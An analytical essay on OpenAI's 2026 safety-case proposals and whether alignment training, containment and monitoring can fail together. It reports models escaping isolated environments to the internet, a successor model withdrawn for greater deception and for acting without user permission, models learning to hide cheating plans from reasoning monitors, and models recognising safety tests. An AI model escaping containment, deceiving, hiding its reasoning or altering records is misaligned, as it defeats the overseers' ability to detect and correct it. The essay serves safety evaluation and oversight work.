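On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Companies would have to write a structured safety argument before such training, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the argument, and any of them could veto the training run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, training would pause automatically.

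The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's safeguards into alignment training, which is meant to make the model act as intended; containment, which limits what it can reach; and monitoring, which is meant to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

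The proposal answers part of the York critique because it requires an argument before the model is finished. However, it covers only reinforcement learning, not how people use the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI had gone further by 18 November, when it announced that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release.

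In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the September guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the "enumeration pattern", presumably because a company can deal with every item on the list and still face a danger that isn't on it, as with a hazard log. He also wants an attempt at serious misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This rule is sensible because it would give the company more evidence than waiting for harm.

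In the newest version of the idea, OpenAI's chief executive and president propose that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce it.

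### Whether the three safeguards can fail together

OpenAI describes its approach as "defense in depth", in which other layers help if one fails. Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each fail in 1% of dangerous situations. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. But suppose that in 1% of the situations the model is more capable than the safeguards' designers expected, and each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing. The probability that all three fail is now at least:

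0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125

That is 1 in 800, or 1,250 times the independent figure. Each safeguard's overall failure rate can still be 1% if it fails about 0.5% of the time in the other situations, so testing the safeguards one at a time wouldn't reveal the difference. (All these figures are invented.)

Greater capability could plausibly weaken both containment and monitoring. InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor, and a model with better hacking skills is also harder to contain. The safeguards may also share errors. OpenAI uses automated investigators to examine suspicious activity and expects models to do most of its security work soon, so a blind spot common to several models could weaken both safeguards.

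One safeguard can also damage another. If training penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. The penalty would seem to improve alignment while making it less useful to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines address this risk by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, because an agent that escapes containment might otherwise change the records investigators rely on.

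Failures can also spread from one model to the next. Developers use models to produce training data and to grade other models, so a misaligned model may pass on its faults before anyone notices. Under the September guidelines, developers should track these uses so they can remove the effects. This is one of the more valuable parts of the proposal, since pausing the original model wouldn't correct the models it had already helped train.

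There is some evidence that the safeguards can fail separately. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in September a model reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Monitoring worked even though containment had failed, which is the purpose of defence in depth. But one detection is weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, because a monitor that caught only half of such breaches would still have an even chance of catching this one.

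OpenAI also tested its improved monitoring in a simulation of the July incident. The company says the monitoring could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence, because the engineers already knew what the monitor had to find. A better test would use incidents unknown to the people who built the monitor and disable another safeguard at the same time.

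### Where the comparison with aircraft and cars breaks down

An aircraft manufacturer can often estimate a valve's failure rate because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. AI developers have no equivalent figure for most kinds of dangerous behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes OpenAI's attempt to produce one with a method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves.

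The researchers tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For types of misbehaviour that became significantly more or less common between models, it predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests, which is close to chance. But these results can't show that failures are as rare as they are in aviation. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had involved one model and none had gone wrong, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.3 in a million. At that rate, a hypothetical service with a billion conversations a week could have up to 2,300 failures a week.

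The method also examines one reply at a time, but some models now work on a task for much longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used one of these models saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI suspended access, used the failures to build new tests, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

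A good record for one model may be weak evidence about the next. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month when OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The newer model was more deceptive in tests and more likely to go ahead without a user's permission, according to thezvi. When an aircraft design changes, the manufacturer can usually identify the changed parts and analyse those again. But further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't intend to change, so the developer can't simply reuse the old model's safety case.

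The most awkward difference between a model and a battery cell is that the model may behave differently because it is being tested. The Decoder reports that when researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it correctly recognised standard safety tests 98.9% to 100% of the time. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model changes its behaviour, but it makes good results harder to interpret, and more tests of the same kind can't remove that doubt.

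OpenAI has asked outsiders to examine part of this problem. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have six people working at the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
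- Strong tests don't cause models to do so.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, a clean test record and months of uneventful internal use may mean only that nobody detected an attempt. Apollo could check the fourth claim first by training a model to hide a known plan and seeing whether the monitors find it. If they didn't, the assessors would need other evidence for the second and third claims.
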